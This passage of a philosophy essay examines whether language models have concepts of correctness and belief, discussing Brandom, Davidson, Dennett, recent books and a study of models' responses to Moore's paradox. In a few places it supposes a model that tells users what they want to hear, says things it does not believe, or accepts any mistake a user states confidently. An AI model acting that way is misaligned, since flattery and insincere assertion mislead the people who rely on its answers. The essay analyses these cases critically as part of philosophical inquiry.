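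The appeal to practice also has a problem, because a whole community can be wrong. Most people say that Reno is east of San Diego, but it is west. If being right meant agreeing with the community, whatever seemed right to most people would be right, and the difficulty about the diary would apply to the whole community. The philosopher Robert Brandom answers that each participant can distinguish between what the others accept and what is so. Someone with a map can hold that everybody else is wrong about Reno, and can give them a reason to change their minds.

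### Giving and asking for reasons

Brandom, developing ideas of Wilfrid Sellars, argues that reliably sorting things is not enough for having a concept. Iron in a sense sorts its surroundings, since it rusts in the wet and stays bright in the dry, and a parrot could be trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who calls a ball red can also conclude that it is coloured, deny that it is green, and take back her claim on learning that the light was red. For Brandom, she has made a commitment, so she must accept what follows from her claim and defend it if someone asks why. Other people, in his terms, keep score of what each speaker has committed herself to and is entitled to say.

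By this standard, a correctness signal that falls when an answer is wrong only responds reliably, as the iron and the parrot do. Applying the concept "wrong" to the answer "BMW" would also involve withdrawing the answer, doubting whatever depended on it and giving a reason, such as that Volvo Buses makes the bus.

Brandom's requirement has an inferential part and a social part, and a language model could meet one without the other. The inferential part is the ability to move correctly from one claim to another, and experiments like the proposed one on Ann's claim could show whether the signal contributes to it. The social part is having the standing of someone whom others hold to what they say. If having a concept requires that standing, no probe could detect whether a model has the concept, just as nobody could learn from examining a whistle that it stops play only when the referee blows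 it.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends the social part in its strongest form. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model, only people enforce standards of correctness and answer for what the model writes, and the model's words count for something only when people take them up. More capable models would not change this, on Fenoglio's view. Some researchers have inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and found that it influenced, though unreliably, what the model reported about its own states. Fenoglio replies that such results reveal causes, whereas a commitment requires a position in which others can challenge, penalise and stop relying on the speaker. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour or internal structure could show that a system occupies this position, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it to one.

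This means that no experiment could refute the view, but it has implausible consequences. If institutions can confer the position, a change in the law could give a model the concept of correctness without changing anything it can do. It seems more natural to say that the model would have gained responsibilities. Taking the position away raises a more serious problem. Courts have sometimes refused to hear testimony from whole classes of people, who did not lose the concept of truth as a result. Fenoglio could answer that their families and neighbours still held them to their word. But even someone whom nobody listened to would presumably keep the concept, because she could still take part if others let her.

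Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a more moderate position, which distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility for them. A system is sensitive to norms if it follows them and adjusts when it breaks them. For example, when a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a chatbot will apologise and use "Canberra" from then on. To be responsible, a speaker must also treat her claims as her own commitments, recognise a mistake as hers, understand the reasons she gives as a defence, and bear the consequences. Leighton thinks that language models take part in linguistic practice because they are sensitive to its norms, but that all the responsibility falls on the people who develop, deploy and use them.

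Leighton's evidence is that corrections don't last. In a new conversation the chatbot may say "Sydney" again. It may also conclude that "action A is correct" in one conversation and the opposite in another, without trying to reconcile the two. Leighton thinks written reasoning and stored memories don't solve this, because they only give the model more text to respond to.

The distinction is useful and gives the correctness signal a clear role, since a signal that led a model to revise its mistakes would be part of what makes the model sensitive to norms. The claim that models entirely lack responsibility is harder to support, since a person who can no longer form new memories may also repeat an error she sincerely admitted an hour ago. Leighton also argues that a chatbot's apology is only a statistically likely continuation. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription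 fallacy, which is to infer from a model's training on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. Leighton says that better training will not close the gap, but also that the argument concerns only current systems. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a system that kept a record of its claims, noticed conflicts between them and retracted the weaker ones in later conversations would do much of what Leighton requires, though it might still be pointless to blame it.

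### Infants and animals

A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" can't defend a claim, but she surely has some idea of a cookie. Leighton uses this example against a different theory, which requires speakers to have complicated intentions about what their hearers will recognise. It is just as much a problem for a theory that requires speakers to give reasons. The monkeys that declined memory tests they were likely to fail are even further from meeting that requirement.

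Brandom accepts much of this consequence. He distinguishes sentience, the kind of awareness that people share with other animals, from sapience, which involves reasons. A defender can add that children move from sentience to sapience gradually. Adults treat a toddler's words as claims before they quite are, and correct them until the child starts to correct herself.

How damaging the objection is depends on the concept. A dog seems to have a concept of food, in at least some sense of the word. It is more plausible that a dog or a baby has no concept of a correct answer, because there are answers only where someone has asked a question. So the normative view could be wrong about concepts in general and still be right about this one.

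### Making sense of behaviour

Davidson held that there is nothing more to a speaker's meanings and beliefs than what a radical interpreter could discover. An example of a radical interpreter is a linguist who meets a speaker of a language that no outsider has studied. The speaker accepts a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, so the linguist guesses that it means "it is raining". Her guess assumes that the speaker has noticed the weather and is sincere. At first she knows neither what the sentence means nor what the speaker believes, and she can work out each only with the help of the other. She therefore has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent. Davidson also thought that every believer has the concept of error.

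Dennett reached a similar view by asking how people predict behaviour. An engineer might predict a chess program's next move from its code, but an opponent will do better by assuming that it wants to win and asking which move it should make. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he counts as a believer anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail. One can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but this adds very little to a description of its switch.

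In its answer about the Volvo B58, Gemma strongly preferred "BMW", so on these views an interpreter would say that it believed BMW made the bus. The probe's low score for "BMW" would matter only if it helped to predict something else Gemma did, such as changing its answer when someone asked it to check. Without such behaviour, the interpreter would have no reason to say that Gemma thought its answer was wrong.

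### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the boldest argument from behaviour. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it replies "Paris", people say that it understood the question and answered it. Cappelen and Dever take this literally. They argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and rarely make mistakes such as attributing beliefs to a pavement. They then draw ordinary inferences from what people say. Whoever answers a question correctly usually knows the answer, whoever knows things has beliefs, and whoever acts usually has aims. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like a person's.

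Cappelen and Dever defend the first step, from answering questions to knowing things, by comparing chatbots to students. Teachers use exams to find out what students know, which makes sense only if correct answers are evidence of knowledge. Someone who accepts this for students but denies it for chatbots needs a special reason.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT has the concept of truth, because it is a speaker and speakers have that concept. A sceptic might agree that real speakers have the concept but argue that ChatGPT lacks it and so is not a real speaker. Cappelen and Dever add that on the leading theories, using "true" in line with the equivalence schema is nearly all the concept requires. They also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth, because most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things. This argument is weak, because pretraining rewards a model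 just as much for predicting novels, advertisements and lies. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that what language models write is governed by a norm of plausibility, so it isn't assertion. Cappelen and Dever respond that people also talk nonsense and invent evidence, and nobody concludes from this that people don't aim at truth.

On these views, finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state to it. It is not necessary because following a rule can depend partly on things outside the rule-follower. A speaker's brain might produce sentences by rough shortcuts, while other people correct her whenever the shortcuts break the rules of grammar. She would be following the rules, although a scan of her brain in mid-sentence would find only the shortcuts. Similarly, a model could follow a standard of correctness even if no direction in its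 activations encodes that standard.

Finding a representation is not enough to establish its content, because the researchers supply the label. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina fires whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. The shape would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina. This is a fair objection to inferring content from a probe alone. It is a weaker objection to experiments that combine a probe with interventions and a theory of content, and Cappelen and Dever allow that such a combination might support conclusions about thought.

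The weakest point in their argument is the claim that people reliably detect minds. People were reliable in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Developers train chatbots on human writing and then on human ratings, so chatbots would probably give the impression of a mind whether or not they had one. The enormous number of users who get that impression adds little evidence, because nearly everyone can share an illusion, as they do when the moon looks larger near the horizon.

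This is a version of the charge of anthropomorphism, that people see human traits where there are none. Fenoglio also makes this charge, calling such attributions a category mistake. Cappelen and Dever make the opposite charge, that the theories which exclude chatbots take human beings as the pattern for every mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with both sides, holding that anthropomorphising assumptions shape both users' judgements about chatbots and traditional philosophical theories. If so, the theories may be too narrow, but that doesn't make the users' judgements any more reliable.

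### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they ask whether language models satisfy existing theories of belief and desire, nearly all of which require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, because models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the models' output and meet several other conditions. They consider the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

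Some of that evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after playing the responding role. More recent coding agents provide richer evidence because they break a task into steps, write code, run tests and change their plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the test has failed and wants it to pass, although its goal comes from the user and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last.

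Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models. Slight changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. If a model calls a claim correct when one person asks and incorrect when another does, an interpreter has no single verdict to attribute to it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe.

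Internal evidence could help decide between these replies. If a model's verdict on a claim changed with the wording but its correctness signal stayed the same, that would suggest the model was telling people what they wanted to hear. If the signal changed along with the verdict, it would be better to describe the model as separate agents, or perhaps as having no beliefs at all. Training a model to speak as historical characters barely moved its truth signal, which fits the idea that a model can say things it doesn't believe. So even a philosopher who attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour may need to look inside the model when its behaviour is inconsistent. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle on theories that require internal representations, because researchers can examine every internal state of a model but have much less evidence about how it behaves.

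### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware that it is raining, but nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore, who discussed such sentences in 1942, explained that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it, so the second half denies what asserting the first half implies. Understanding why the sentence is absurd therefore requires some grasp of what an assertion commits a speaker to, which makes it a useful test for both traditions.

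Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave sentences of this kind to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models. They built the sentences from 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Like people, the models as a group accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). Rewording the sentences did not generally make the models more likely to accept them, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

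The researchers then changed the situation. In the new version, a teacher asked Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply that one believes it, so "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" now makes sense. The table gives the average change in how often the models accepted each kind of sentence, in percentage points:

| Sentence | Models reasoning first | Models answering at once |
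|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

The models responded mainly to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or only reading it. An interpreter who had only these results would have good reason to credit the models with some understanding of assertion.

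In a further test that complicates this, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked the models how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the models that she had said one of Moore's sentences and asked how likely each situation was. A model that understood the sentence by thinking about speakers should accept only the situations in which it would expect a speaker to say it. But the models often accepted situations in which they did not expect Robin to say it. They accepted 2 to 34 percent of these when they answered at once, depending on the model family, and 27 to 58 percent when they reasoned first. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

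That conclusion is plausible, but the mismatch is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it was unsafe, but many of them also accepted this as a situation in which she might say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." By the study's own theory, an ideal listener should accept it too. So these models judged the sentence correctly, and the mismatch arose because their predictions of what Robin would say were too strict. A sensible listener also allows for people who say things they shouldn't. The study compares the models with people on the first task but gives no human results for this one, and people may be inconsistent in the same way.

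All these questions are about Robin. Leighton's distinction depends on whether a model treats its own claims as commitments, and to find that out, researchers would have to test what the model does after making a claim. For example, a model that has called an intermediate result wrong should not then use it.

### Whether internal evidence can undercut an attribution

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could talk about errors as well as anyone, and an interpreter judging only by its behaviour would credit it with a concept of correctness. But it only looks up the conversation so far in a list and prints the next line. Most people agree that it understands nothing, which suggests that behaviour alone can't be enough for having a concept.

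No language model is literally a Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point out that models write text that is not in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. A Blockhead's list of stored replies would also be impossibly long. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, a conversation of 100 tokens could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

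Cappelen and Dever reply instead that behaving in a certain way is strong evidence of a mind, though they don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving that way. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't change that. Likewise, they argue, the bare possibility of Blockhead is no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands us.

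This reply works, but it also makes internal evidence relevant. Evidence against Jones loses its force if a camera recorded someone else committing the murder. Cappelen and Dever say that a correct answer is normally a sign of reasoning, but not if the answerer had memorised it. So finding out how a model produces its judgements can defeat an attribution that its behaviour had supported.

If a teacher finds that the child marking sums has been using an answer key, she will stop thinking that the child understands addition. Similarly, if researchers found that a model calls an answer wrong only when the user sounds doubtful, they would have little reason to say that it was judging the answer. Followers of Davidson and Dennett could accept these conclusions too, because each discovery helps predict further behaviour. The child will mark sums incorrectly if the key is wrong, and the model will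 accept any mistake that a user states confidently.

Failing to find a correctness signal would be much weaker evidence, since the model might store the information in a form that the probe can't detect. Researchers would usually need to find the process that produces the judgements and show that it has little to do with correctness in order to undercut the attribution.

Such a discovery would also matter on Brandom's view. People stop relying on a witness when they learn that she was reading from a script, and they would have the same reason to stop relying on a model whose verdicts followed the user's tone. Fenoglio would agree that they should stop, but would add that the model had no standing in the first place.
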